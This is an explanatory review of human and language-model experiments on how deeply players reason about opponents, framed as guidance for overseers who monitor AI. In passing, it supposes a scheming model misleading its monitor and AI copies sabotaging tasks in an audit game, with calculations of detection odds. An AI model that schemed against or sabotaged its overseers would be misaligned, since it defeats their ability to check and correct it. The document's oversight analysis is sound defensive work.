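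The most one-sided comparison was with a policy designed for perfectly rational attackers. SU-BRQR had a higher average than that policy in all 22 cases against the experts, and the difference was significant in 19. The experts were somewhat more precise than the workers (λ of 0.91 compared with 0.77), but not nearly precise enough to justify assuming perfect rationality.

None of this measures depth of reasoning. The attackers saw the guard probabilities, so they could find the best target with one calculation per gate, without working out what the defender expected of them. They chose once in each game, and their choices didn't affect the guards they would face next, so they had no reason to mislead the defender. A scheming model under long-term monitoring might have such a reason.

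### Attackers who return

Later experiments had the same people attack repeatedly while the defender learned from them. In *A Game of Thrones*, Kar, Fang and colleagues ran a poaching game on a 25-cell map with nine rangers. On average, 38 people completed all five rounds of each version, which took a little over two weeks. In the first round, the defender had no data and used the maximin policy. After that, each defender fitted its own model to the attacks so far and changed the patrols.

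In the second round, every model-based defender except one did significantly worse than one that kept the maximin policy. On one map, an improved version of the 2013 model lost an average of 5.26, compared with 0.18 for the maximin policy. On another map, it did better than maximin from the third round on, but needed all five rounds to make up for its early losses. A variant that prepared for the worst attacker seen so far also failed in the second round. It chose its worst case from a set fitted to the same inadequate data, so its losses were not capped against every attacker.

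Kar and colleagues attribute these losses more to the data's lack of variety than to its quantity. One round of maximin patrols had shown the players only a few levels of protection, so their choices gave little evidence of how they would respond to others. In one early fit to 48 players, the 2013 model even estimated that poachers were *attracted* to well-guarded cells. If that were true, the best patrol would be a fixed one that always leaves several cells unguarded. An ε-safe policy with a small ε would have ruled out such a patrol regardless of the data, but Kar and colleagues didn't include one in the comparison.

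The exception in the second round was their own model, SHARP. It accounts for players' tendency to return to the kind of target where they succeeded (75% did, against 52% after a failure), and it gives this pattern little weight in early rounds and more in later ones. When they removed that early caution, SHARP did significantly worse, though still better than the improved 2013 model. SHARP doesn't guarantee a limit on losses, but its caution resembles the data biased response in poker, which also relies more on the prediction as evidence accumulates. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games*, an extended version of the study, reports that SHARP again did better than the other models when the game was played at a national park in Indonesia, this time with wildlife security experts as the poachers.

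## How deeply people reason about each other

Economists measure depth of reasoning in games where each player has to predict the other. Figures such as the default τ of 1.5 come from their experiments with people. The security games didn't measure depth of reasoning, because the attackers could see the guard probabilities.

Nagel had groups of 15 to 18 people play the guessing game for four rounds, with a prize of 20 German marks (about $13) in each. When the target was two-thirds of the average, the average guess in the first round was 36.7. Nobody guessed 0, the equilibrium. Almost half of the guesses were close to the level-1 or level-2 answer, and only 6–10% were at level 3 or beyond. The target was about 25, so a player who stopped at level 2 and guessed 22 would have come much closer than one who reasoned all the way to 0.

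People might stop early only because the arithmetic is tiresome. Arad and Rubinstein (2012), in *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, designed a game with almost no arithmetic, which Alaoui and Penta later adapted. In the original, players request 11 to 20 shekels, the bonus for requesting exactly one less than the other player is 20, and a tie earns nothing extra. These are the requests of 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who hadn't studied game theory:

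| Request | Level | Share in equilibrium | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11–14 | 6–9 | 0% | 13% |

The students' explanations suggest that the bottom three rows don't contain a sizeable group of deep reasoners. Most of those who requested 17, 18 or 19 described a chain of best responses. Those who requested 16 or less had often just guessed, and only one student described a fourth step. Six students noticed that the chain eventually loops back to 20 (the best response to 11), so a few people could follow it much further than their requests indicate.

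People might also stop because each further step in this game costs them one more guaranteed shekel. Arad and Rubinstein therefore ran a version in which every number from 11 to 19 guaranteed the same 17 shekels. People didn't reason more deeply. Only 9% reached level 3, and 40% chose the level-1 number. A third version made 20 more attractive by also giving the bonus to a player who requested 20 against an opponent who requested 11, and 10% reached level 3. Arad and Rubinstein conclude that people rarely take a fourth step because they don't believe that others take more than two. Lindner and Sutter, in *Level-k reasoning and time pressure in the 11-20 money request game*, found similarly shallow reasoning, with little learning when people played repeatedly.

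### Telling levels from other rules

A guess of 22 in Nagel's game could come from a level-2 player, or from someone who rules out guesses above 66.7, takes the midpoint of the remaining range, 33.3, and guesses two-thirds of that. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, separated these two ways of thinking by giving each player different limits and a different target. Their 16 games had lower limits of 100 or 300, upper limits of 500 or 900, and targets of 0.5, 0.7, 1.3 or 1.5 times the partner's guess.

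Suppose a player must guess between 100 and 500 and aims for 0.7 times the partner's guess, while the partner must guess between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.3 times the player's guess:

| How the player reasons | Guess expected from the partner | Player's own guess |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 600 (middle of the partner's range) | 420 |
| Level 2 | 390 (1.3 × the middle of the player's range) | 273 |
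| Level 3 | 546 (1.3 × 420) | 382 |
| Rules out senseless guesses, then takes the midpoint | 475 (middle of 300–650) | 333 |
| Equilibrium | 300 (the partner's lower limit) | 210 |

A subject's guesses over 16 games can identify how they reason. Of 88 subjects, 43 guessed within 0.5 of a single type's guess in at least seven games. Luck can't explain this, since each guess could take at least 200 values. Twenty of the 43 were level 1, twelve were level 2, three were level 3 and eight played the equilibrium.

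The other 45 were harder to classify. Costa-Gomes and Crawford added statistical tests and records of which limits and targets each subject had looked up, and reliably classified 55 subjects in total. Only one of these was level 3, and ten were equilibrium players. The remaining 33 subjects, more than a third, didn't reliably fit any type.

The number of people assigned to each level also depends on which types the analysis includes. Stahl and Wilson (1995), in *On Players Models of Other Players*, had people play symmetric games with three actions each and sorted them into five types by their beliefs about others. They also tested for a type with correct expectations about everyone's behaviour, and rejected it. One of the five types, "worldly", responds to a mixture of level-1 and equilibrium players. An earlier analysis without this type had found many level-2 players, but almost none remained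 once it was included. Costa-Gomes and Crawford found no significant number of worldly players in their own data and suspect that Stahl and Wilson were wrong to reject level 2.

*Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) relies on fewer assumptions about how people reason. It uses "ring games", in which player 1's payoff depends on player 2's action, player 2's on player 3's, player 3's on player 4's, and player 4's on player 1's. Everyone plays all four positions in two games that differ only in player 4's payoffs. In each game, player 4 has one action that is best whatever player 1 does, but that action differs between the two games.

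A rational person in position 4 switches actions between the two games. In position 3, the person's own payoffs are the same in both games, so switching makes sense only if they expect player 4 to be rational. Switching in position 2 requires a belief about what player 3 thinks about player 4, and switching in position 1 requires a belief about what player 2 thinks player 3 thinks about player 4. An observer can therefore infer how deeply a person reasons from how far back from position 4 they still switch.

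In Kneeland's data, 93% of subjects were rational and 71% also expected others to be rational. The beliefs of 44% went one step deeper, and those of 22% went deep enough for them to switch in position 1. The other experiments found far less deep reasoning, perhaps partly because the ring gives people an obvious place to start. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020) warn in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games* that the choice of game can distort the depth of reasoning an experiment measures.

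### Skill, stakes and experience

Camerer and colleagues estimated τ for 24 groups who played the guessing game and found a median of 1.61. In a further 60 estimates from other games, the median was 1.55 and the middle half ran from 0.98 to 2.21. Those figures are the basis for using 1.5 as a default, but they hide large differences between groups. The last column below is the share of players at level 4 or above in a Poisson distribution with that τ:

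| Players | τ | 90% confidence interval | Implied share at level 4 or above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech board | 0.5 | 0.1–0.9 | 0.2% |
| Chief executives | 1.0 | 0.3–1.8 | 2% |
| US high school students | 1.6 | 1.1–2.2 | 8% |
| People with economics doctorates | 2.3 | 1.4–3.5 | 20% |
| Portfolio managers | 2.8 | 2.0–3.7 | 31% |
| Newspaper readers who entered a contest | 3.0 | 3.0–3.1 | 35% |
| Game theorists | 3.7 | 2.8–4.7 | 51% |

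People with analytical training seem to reason more deeply, and so do people who choose to take part, as the newspaper readers did. Seniority in business doesn't seem to raise the level of reasoning. Human attackers also choose to take part, so an estimate from ordinary students is likely to be too low for them.

Higher stakes may have a similar effect. In a version of the guessing game with an equilibrium of 72, raising the stakes from $1 to $4 per round roughly doubled τ. The high-stakes group had only 14 people, though, and the two confidence intervals overlap. Camerer and colleagues also note that asking people what they expect others to do sometimes makes them take more steps, so measuring depth can increase it.

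With practice, people in Nagel's game moved quickly toward the equilibrium. The median guess in the two-thirds sessions fell from around 30 in the first round to 10 or less in the fourth. But the most common depth of reasoning, counted from the previous round's average instead of from 50, stayed at two steps. Nagel explains the change with a simple learning rule. Players whose guess was too large a fraction of the previous round's average choose a smaller fraction in the next round, and those whose fraction was too small choose a larger one. The rule fitted about 73% of the adjustments people made after losing a round. Players can therefore adapt well without reasoning any more deeply.

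Nagel's conclusion that depth didn't increase holds for the typical player, but a minority may have reasoned more deeply in later rounds. In the two-thirds sessions, the share of guesses three or more steps below the previous round's average was 19% in rounds 2 and 3 and 33% in round 4. With a target of one-half, it was 29% in round 2, 17% in round 3 and 44% in round 4.

Studies of businesses provide some evidence from outside the laboratory. Crawford and colleagues discuss work by Avi Goldfarb and Mo Xiao, who applied a cognitive hierarchy model to firms entering local US telephone markets after the Telecommunications Act of 1996. More experienced and better-educated managers tended to choose markets with fewer competitors, as one would expect if they were better at predicting their rivals. The estimated level of strategic reasoning rose after a shakeout in the industry. Ali Hortaçsu and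 co-authors studied bidding in the Texas electricity market and found that larger firms bid more strategically than smaller ones. In both cases, strategic ability varied widely even though real money was at stake. The rise after the shakeout could have come from managers learning or from weaker firms leaving. The difference matters to an overseer because only learning would suggest that an individual opponent reasons more deeply with experience.

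### Why the few deepest reasoners matter

With τ = 1.5, about 19% of players are at level 3 or above and 6.6% are at level 4 or above. The probability that 20 independently drawn opponents include nobody at level 4 or above is

0.934²⁰ = 0.26

so there is a 74% chance of meeting at least one, even though the average opponent takes only one and a half steps.

In the guessing game, the average is all a player needs to know, because it determines the winning number. A defender faces each opponent separately. Suppose its safeguards stop everyone up to level 3, and each deeper opponent does 100 units of damage. Three groups of opponents could all have an average level of 1.5:

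| Group | Share at level 4 or above | Chance of at least one among 20 | Expected damage from 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half at level 0, half at level 3 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Poisson distribution | 6.6% | 74% | 131 |
| 90% at level 1, 10% at level 6 | 10% | 88% | 200 |

An overseer who knew only the average couldn't tell these groups apart.

As before, the tail matters only if deeper opponents can do harm that the others can't, which isn't so in the audit game.

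Twenty copies of one AI model are also not independent draws. If they all reason to the same depth, there is a 6.6% chance that all 20 are at level 4 or above, and otherwise none are. The expected number of deep reasoners is 1.3, the same as for 20 independent draws. An overseer of many different models should therefore expect to meet a deep reasoner fairly soon, while an overseer of a single model will probably not meet one but could suffer far greater damage if it does.

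Small errors in τ change the tail much more than the average. At τ = 1, 1.9% of players are at level 4 or above, compared with 14.3% at τ = 2. The chance that a group of 20 includes at least one such player rises from 32% to 95%. Camerer and colleagues' confidence intervals typically span about one unit, so even a fairly good estimate of the average can leave the tail uncertain by a factor of seven.

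### Does the Poisson form create the tail?

Few of these experiments observed level-4 players directly. The 6.6% is extrapolated from a Poisson distribution fitted to the common levels, so a critic can fairly say that the tail is assumed.

Camerer and colleagues compared the one-parameter Poisson distribution with one that let the share of people at each level up to 7 vary freely. In four of five data sets, the extra freedom improved the fit (the log likelihood) by less than 1%. They later defended the Poisson form in *Cognitive Hierarchy*. But this test depends mostly on the levels where most people are. A sample of 50 would contain about three people at level 4 or above if the true share were 6.6%, and one or two if it were 3%, which is too small a difference to detect reliably. In the two-thirds game, cognitive hierarchy players from level 3 up also make nearly the same guess, so it is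 hard to tell their level from their guesses.

Kneeland's ring games can distinguish more levels. In the *Supplement to "Identifying Higher-Order Rationality"* (2015), Kneeland classifies each of the 116 subjects, and 26 of them reach the fourth order, the highest the design can detect. Orders of rationality aren't quite the same as levels, but the comparison is still informative:

| Depth of at least | Poisson, τ = 1.5 | Poisson, τ = 2.4 | Kneeland's subjects |
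|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 91% | 93% |
| 2 | 44% | 69% | 71% |
| 3 | 19% | 43% | 44% |
| 4 | 7% | 22% | 22% |

In this experiment, a Poisson distribution with the usual default average of 1.5 badly underestimates the tail, but one with a higher average matches it almost exactly.

Arad and Rubinstein also fitted a Poisson distribution to their students' requests in the 11–20 game and got a mean of 2.36, close to the one that fits Kneeland's data. It implies that 21% of the students were at level 4 or above, yet only one in 108 described a fourth step. In the cognitive hierarchy model, everyone from level 3 up requests 17, so many of the students who requested 17 can be counted as deeper reasoners without any evidence that they were. Based on the students' own descriptions, the chance of at least one level-4 player among 20 is about 17%, compared with 99% if the share is 21%.

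In Costa-Gomes and Crawford's experiment, people mostly either took one or two steps of reasoning or played the equilibrium. They found one to three level-3 players, depending on the method, but between 8 and 14 equilibrium players. These results don't fit a smooth curve such as a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.5, which has more people at level 3 than at all higher levels together.

The game theorists in Camerer and colleagues' table show a similar gap. A τ of 3.7 reproduces their average guess of 19.1, and the model then predicts guesses clustered around 16, with a standard deviation of 9.2. But the most common guess was 0, and the standard deviation was 21.8. Many of these players evidently knew the equilibrium and chose it, which a single value of τ can't capture.

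Cognitive hierarchy models are much better at predicting average behaviour. Camerer and colleagues calculated how much a player would gain by best-responding to the model's forecast, using a τ estimated from other data sets. The gain would be 17% to 71% of what perfect knowledge of the others' choices would add, compared with −4% to 39% for best-responding to the equilibrium forecast.

Models that combine levels of reasoning with noisy responses tend to predict best when researchers fit competing models to some choices and test them on others, though the fitted parameters don't always make sense as descriptions of how people think. The experiments in *Heterogeneous quantal response equilibrium and cognitive hierarchies* (2009) also support noisy choice, and in some of the games people underestimated how precisely others respond to payoffs. An overseer could reasonably use such a model to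 forecast how most human opponents would divide their attacks, but would need separate evidence about the opponents who reason most deeply.

### The choice of anchor

Researchers choose the level-0 behavior from which they count levels of reasoning, and a poor choice can make thoughtful players look naive. Camerer and colleagues assume that level-0 players choose at random. In three of Stahl and Wilson's 12 games, people often chose the equilibrium action, which no number of best responses to random play would reach. With those games included, the best single estimate of τ, the average level, was 0, as if nobody had thought strategically. Camerer and colleagues excluded the three games and got an estimate of 1.54.

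The anchor can also make people seem to reason more deeply than they do. In hide-and-seek experiments, one player hides an object in one of several labelled places and another looks for it. Vincent Crawford and Nagore Iriberri explained people's choices with an anchor that favours places that stand out, and their best fit included many level-3 and level-4 players. Arad and Rubinstein doubt that these levels are real. They cite Stefan Penczynski, who examined the arguments people gave for their choices in the same game. He found no common starting point, and few people took more than two steps. The model also predicts poorly when the anchor comes from people's own reports of which places stand out, although a simple modification restores the fit.

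Arad and Rubinstein designed their game partly to avoid this problem, by giving players a natural starting point that monitoring lacks. Requesting 19 is the best response if the other player is most likely to request 20, and also if they choose at random, so the first step of reasoning doesn't depend much on the anchor.

Moving the anchor by one step greatly changes the estimated share of deep reasoners. In the guessing game with a target of one-half, a guess of 12.5 is two steps from 50 and three from 100. If everyone in a Poisson population with τ = 1.5 were one step deeper than the analyst had counted, the share at level 4 or above would be 19% instead of 6.6%, and the chance of at least one such reasoner among 20 opponents would rise from 74% to 99%, even though nobody's behaviour had changed. An overseer can partly avoid this problem by estimating how often opponents take a particular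 harmful action, without first assigning each of them a level.

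## How deeply language models reason in the same games

Researchers have given language models many of the same games, usually by sending a model the same prompt many times and treating each answer as a different person's. Siting Lu's early guessing-game experiments put models between level 0 and level 1. Later estimates were higher but varied widely from game to game.

Kader and Lee (2025), in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models*, compared three ordinary chat models (GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash) with three reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The reasoning models were o1-preview, Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. All six are now old, and companies have since released much stronger ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Each model played the games it was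 given 100 times. These are the fitted values of τ, the average level, for the reasoning models and for people in earlier experiments:

| Game | o1-preview | Claude Sonnet 4 Thinking | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of the average, 11 players | 4.42 | 4.00 | 2.46 | 0.00 |
| One-half of the average | 2.52 | 2.83 | 2.12 | 1.08 |
| Four-thirds of the average | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.36 |
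| Two-thirds of the average, 2 players | 7.09 | 2.33 | 1.86 | 0.00 |
| Costa-Gomes and Crawford's 16 guessing games | 2.84 | 1.94 | 1.51 | 1.78 |
| 11–20 game | 1.21 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

The common claim that reasoning models take about three steps comes from the fifth row and describes only o1-preview. The same model's estimated depth ranges from about 1 to 7, depending on the game.

The estimate of 7.09 doesn't show seven steps of reasoning, because with two players the lower number always wins. Choosing 0 is therefore best whatever the other player does, and a model that notices this doesn't have to reason about the other player at all. The four-thirds game should also be easy, because the guesses rise from 50 to 66.7 to 88.9 and reach the limit of 100 at the third step, but the estimates fell sharply there. Kader and Lee suspect that the models' training text mostly covered versions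 in which the guesses go down.

The human column is also an uncertain benchmark. Nagel's subjects get a τ of 0.00 in the first row, though almost half of their guesses were close to level 1 or level 2. Arad and Rubinstein's students get 3.14 in the last row, while Arad and Rubinstein's own fit to the same data gave 2.36. Under a level-k fit, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking's answers in that game showed reasoning at least as deep as people's, but the cognitive hierarchy fit gave it a τ of only 1.00 because a Poisson distribution can't fit answers with several peaks.

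GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Flash didn't play the 16 guessing games. In practice questions that told them the other player's guess and asked for the best response, they got almost every answer wrong. A low reasoning level in the games would therefore have reflected poor arithmetic as much as shallow reasoning about others.

Another early project, the benchmark CHBench, fitted level-k and cognitive hierarchy models to language models' choices. According to Zhang and Sarkar, it stops at level 4 because higher levels didn't improve the fit. In a second, Alekseenko and co-authors replicated 16 guessing experiments with language models and found that the models changed their guesses when the prompt described different opponents. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) reports that those models guessed about 18 where people guessed about 37. A guess of 18 is roughly two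 and a half steps of reasoning from a starting point of 50.

Some scores of this kind have been wrong. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects two errors in its own first release. When the software couldn't read a model's answer, it recorded a default move as the model's choice, and it also compared models with the wrong equilibrium. The first error is especially likely with reasoning models, because they can reach their length limit before answering.

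### Games in which every level acts differently

Zhang and Sarkar's experiment from August 2026 avoids several of these problems, because it uses only games in which every level up to some limit K has its own action:

a(j) ≠ a(k) for all 0 ≤ j < k ≤ K

Every game in which players choose from a limited set of whole numbers has a largest K, because the chain of best responses must eventually repeat a number.

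Their new game puts five players in a ring. Each picks a whole number from 1 to 20 and receives that many points. A player gets 10 extra points for a number exactly 3 below the left neighbour's, and 3 extra points for a number exactly 7 above the right neighbour's. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. Everyone else expects both neighbours to be one level lower:

| Level | Expected number from both neighbours | Points for going 3 below | Points for going 7 above | Choice |
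|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 27 | not possible | 17 |
| 2 | 17 | 24 | not possible | 14 |
| 3 | 14 | 21 | not possible | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| 5 | 18 | 25 | not possible | 15 |
| 6 | 15 | 22 | not possible | 12 |
| 7 | 12 | 19 | 22 | 19 |
| 8 | 19 | 26 | not possible | 16 |
| 9 | 16 | 23 | not possible | 13 |
| 10 | 13 | 20 | 23 | 20 |

Picking 20 without a bonus always pays 20. At level 4, picking 3 below the neighbours pays only 18, so the player jumps up to 18 and collects the smaller bonus. Players at levels 0 to 9 all pick different numbers, and level-10 players return to 20.

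The jumps matter because a model could otherwise find the answer without reasoning about anyone. After working out 20, 17 and 14, it could keep subtracting 3, but in the ring game this gives 8 at level 4, which is wrong, and wrong answers at every deeper level. Zhang and Sarkar's other three games don't have this safeguard, so a model could score highly in them by continuing a sequence. In an 11–20 game moved to the range 50–70, each level goes down by 2. In an auction where both players pay their bids, each level bids 1 more, and in a bargaining game, each level demands 1 less until the final step.

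### Told the level, or left to infer it

Zhang and Sarkar tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.6 27B, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek v4 Pro against opponents at levels 0 to 9, so the correct answers ran from level 1 to level 10. In one condition the prompt described how the opponent reasoned. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past moves, which the experimenters generated with a quantal response model. The table shows how often the models gave exactly the right number, with the least noisy past moves (λ = 10):

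| Game | Sonnet 4.6, told the level | Other three models, told the level | All four models, inferring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 49% | 89–91% | 81–91% |
| All-pay auction | 54% | 88–93% | 10–18% |
| Bargaining | 49% | 84–88% | 0.5–2.5% |
| Ring | 41% | 71–87% | 55–66% |

In the ring game, Qwen and DeepSeek answered correctly about 86% of the time when told the level, which the subtract-3 shortcut can't explain. These models can evidently follow a chain of ten best responses when told how long it should be, while few people go past three in comparable games. However, this result measures capacity and doesn't show how many steps the models would take if they weren't told.

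Sonnet 4.6's low scores look more like miscounting than a limit on depth. Its answers were within one level of the right one at least 91% of the time in every game. Beyond level 4, it typically stopped one step short, so it picked the same number as its opponent instead of the best response to that number. Zhang and Sarkar examined its written reasoning and found that the individual steps were correct but the chain was too short.

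The prompt's wording may have caused Sonnet's errors. For opponents up to level 3, the prompt described the opponent's thinking in nested sentences ("They assume you are a basic strategist..."). From level 4 on, it only named the level. Sonnet's errors began at about the point where the wording changed, so either the greater depth or the new wording could explain them. Gemma's accuracy fell only at levels 9 and 10, well after the change in wording, so a real limit on depth is more plausible for Gemma.

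The results for inferred levels are harder to interpret. At first sight they show that models are bad at working out how an opponent thinks. But Zhang and Sarkar scored an answer as correct only if it was the best response to the opponent's *intended* move, while the models saw noisy moves. Applying their formula to a level-4 opponent shows how much this matters:

| Game | Opponent's intended number | Its share of past moves | Answer scored as correct | Best reply to the noisy moves |
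|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | 62 | 94% | 60 | 60 |
| All-pay auction | 4 | 63% | 5 | 6 |
| Bargaining | 16 | 46% | 15 | 12 |

In the bargaining game, a demand of 15 fails whenever the opponent asks for a little less than usual. It earns 5.6 on average, while a demand of 12 earns 8.9. A model that handled the noise perfectly would therefore score close to zero in this game. In the auction, such a model would usually be one level too high, and the tested models were within one level 78–90% of the time. In the ring game, the scored answer and the best reply agree only at some levels.

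A similar problem affects the deepest opponent in the modified 11–20 game. In 64 of 80 trials, the models answered 70, the level-0 number, instead of 50. Zhang and Sarkar describe this as falling back on a default, even though the models had correctly predicted the opponent's move. But 70 earns 70 for certain, while 50 earns only about 68.3 on average against such noisy moves, so the models may have had good reason to be cautious.

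The gap between 90% in one game and under 3% in another is therefore weak evidence of how deeply the models reason, though none of this proves that they made these calculations.

Zhang and Sarkar also checked how often a model, given only the past moves, wrote that the opponent was reasoning about the model's own choice. Nothing in the prompt suggested this. The rates differed widely:

| Model | Wrote about the opponent's view of it | Accuracy when it did | Accuracy when it didn't |
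|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6% | 40% | 19% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 28% | 30% | 12% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 39% | 21% | 16% |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 66% | 21% | 10% |

All four models did better in the trials where they wrote such a remark, but the remarks may have been more common in the easier games. The model with the fewest of them also had the highest accuracy in both columns. And a model can take an opponent's beliefs into account without writing it down, so these rates are probably minimums. (A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, read all the transcripts, and any mistakes it made would carry over.)

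### Recall of famous games

Textbooks, papers and websites have explained the two-thirds game thousands of times, so a model that answers 0 or 22 may have remembered the number rather than calculated it. Teo (2026) argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that models mostly retrieve solutions to famous games. If so, a test with a famous game measures what was in the training text, and the result may not carry over to situations nobody has written about.

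Removing the familiar features tests this directly. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) generated random tables of payoffs for two players with opposed interests and asked a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for the equilibrium. The model solved named textbook games perfectly. With four attempts at each random table, it came close enough to the equilibrium to count as correct in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five.

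Those scores look worse when compared with two simple strategies. Putting equal weight on every action succeeded in 18% of the two-action games and 4% of the five-action ones. Choosing the single action with the best worst case succeeded in 72% of the two-action games and 28% of the five-action ones. Showing the model three solved examples cut its success in the smallest games from 34% to 10%. Nie and colleagues think the examples encouraged it to copy a template.

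But the model could learn the skill. After training on solved games with two and three actions, it succeeded in 61% of the larger, five-action games. An overseer who had tested the model before this training would have badly underestimated it soon afterward.

Nie and colleagues measured closeness to equilibrium, not depth of reasoning, and their main result comes from one small model. They also tested a larger model, Qwen3-32B, but only 8% of its answers followed the required format, so its near-zero scores are uninformative.

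Changing the payoffs of a known game is another way to test for recall. Georgousis and co-authors did this, and Zhang and Sarkar report that the models kept playing the textbook strategy when it was no longer the equilibrium. The collapse in Kader and Lee's four-thirds game is also consistent with recall.

Teo's experiments suggest that a model's level of reasoning is set during training and doesn't change during play. The experiments used Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In the two-thirds game, larger models generally guessed lower, with two exceptions.

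The largest model guessed 44.4 at every temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. That number is the second cut-off in the reasoning that starts from 100, but it isn't a step in the reasoning that starts from 50. The model therefore took either two steps or none, depending on which starting point is used.

The other exception was the model with 3 billion parameters. When Teo stored its weights in a compressed four-bit form, it guessed about 0.9, almost exactly the level-10 answer. In eight-bit form it guessed 44.5. Teo treats the low guess as an artefact rather than a sign of deeper reasoning. It shows how easily a formula that turns guesses into levels can produce a nonsensical result.

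Teo tested whether levels change over time with a ten-round game in which four players each get 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 to every player, so contributing helps the group but leaves the contributor with less. People start by contributing about half their tokens and then give 0.91 fewer each round. Models of every size slightly increased their contributions over the rounds. Even when the last round was announced and there was nothing to gain from further goodwill, the largest model kept contributing at all but one temperature.

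That is weak evidence about depth of reasoning. Contributions depend on generosity as well as strategic reasoning, and Teo found that training a model to follow instructions raised its opening contribution more than anything else. The models are also small and old. Teo cites a benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models, including more capable ones, did stop cooperating in the last round. In Kader and Lee's ten-round guessing games, five of the six models moved close to the equilibrium as they saw the results of earlier rounds. They could have learned to do this without reasoning more deeply, but their responses were not fixed.

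### Stronger models and new games

The best evidence on late-2026 models comes from games that no model could have memorised. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates new two-player betting games, each with its own deck, hidden cards and rounds. Twelve models played more than 40,000 matches in 50 of these games. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash joined in September 2026.

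In the 27 games that Shadarevian and colleagues could solve, five leading models broke even on average against an opponent that played the exact equilibrium, while the three weakest lost 0.88 chips per deal. GPT-6 Astra chose an action that was optimal against equilibrium play in 99.1% of its decisions. The leading models' advantage over the weak ones didn't shrink in games that were less like poker, which suggests they weren't only recalling poker strategy. So the failure that Nie and colleagues found in a small model doesn't seem to extend to the strongest ones, at least in games small enough to solve.

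The experiment doesn't measure levels of reasoning, so this result doesn't show unlimited depth. A player who computes the equilibrium isn't at any particular level. Breaking even against an equilibrium opponent can also be easy, since every strategy does it in rock-paper-scissors.

Equilibrium play can lose to shallow opponents. In one three-card game, a player who bets holds either a king or a jack, and the other player knows this. At equilibrium, the player bets every king and bluffs with the jack 9 times in 13. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed, but its opponent, Llama 3.3 70B, called every bet, so each bluff lost six chips. GPT-6 Astra came first in the tournament overall but did worse than average in this game. Its reasoning was correct for an ideal opponent, and it had no way to detect that Llama was playing naively.

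When the prompt did describe the opponent's strategy, models used the information well. In five of the solved games, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.81 and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 0.71, both to about 1, where 0 is the worst possible response and 1 is the best. This matches what Zhang and Sarkar found when the model knew its opponent's level.

A second model also rated about 9,800 written explanations of moves for how far they reasoned about the opponent. The top rating went to explanations that considered how the opponent might be anticipating the player. Higher ratings weren't associated with higher winnings, even in games where the opponent's behaviour mattered most. But each match was a single deal against an unknown opponent, so players had little information on which to base such reasoning. Longer play might give a different result.

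Allowing models to reason for longer raised their winnings in all four families that Shadarevian and colleagues tried. The gain was statistically significant in only one family, and that result came from three games.

One recent result favours people over models. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments of Colonel Blotto, in which players divide a fixed force among several battlefields. People did better in the tournament with equal numbers of human and model entries. They more often chose allocations of intermediate sophistication, while the models' entries were simpler and more alike. Reasoning helped only players who reached the right depth, and reasoning too deeply was no better than using a primitive strategy.

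### What a distribution means for copies of one model

A cognitive hierarchy model fitted to people's answers describes how a population divides into levels of reasoning. When it is fitted to 100 answers from one language model, it describes how often that model gives each answer to that prompt. o1-preview's τ of 2.84 puts 32% of the Poisson distribution at level 4 or above, but this doesn't mean that 32 of 100 deployed copies are deep reasoners and the rest are not.

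Copies of a model that see the same prompt tend to act alike. In Teo's guessing games, each model's answers clustered at one or two numbers, while people's were spread over many. Raising the temperature widened the clusters but didn't create the separate groups that people form. Shadarevian and colleagues gave each model the same prompt ten times at points where the equilibrium requires a random choice. GPT-6 Astra's answer varied at only 9% of those points.

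Repeating the same trial added little information in Zhang and Sarkar's study. They ran 3,200 trials per model, 20 for each of 160 combinations of game, level and type of information. When they allowed for similar answers within a combination, the error margins became about four times as wide. Because margins shrink with the square root of the number of trials, the 3,200 trials gave about as much information as 190 independent ones.

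This changes how an overseer should count tests. An earlier calculation needed 29 clean tests to show with 95% confidence that a model sabotages fewer than 10% of tasks. If repeats of one prompt have a correlation of 0.9, then 29 repeats are worth

29 / (1 + 28 × 0.9) = 1.1

independent tests. The overseer needs 29 different situations, and running one of them 29 times is almost no better than running it once.

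Correlation also changes the chance of a large loss. Suppose 20 copies each make one attempt in the audit game, where missed sabotage causes a loss of 3 in A and 1 in B. The overseer always audits A, and each copy has a 20% chance of choosing B. The expected loss is 4 whether or not the copies choose independently. If they choose independently, the chance of losing more than 10 is below 0.1%. If they all make the same choice, there is a 20% chance of losing 20.

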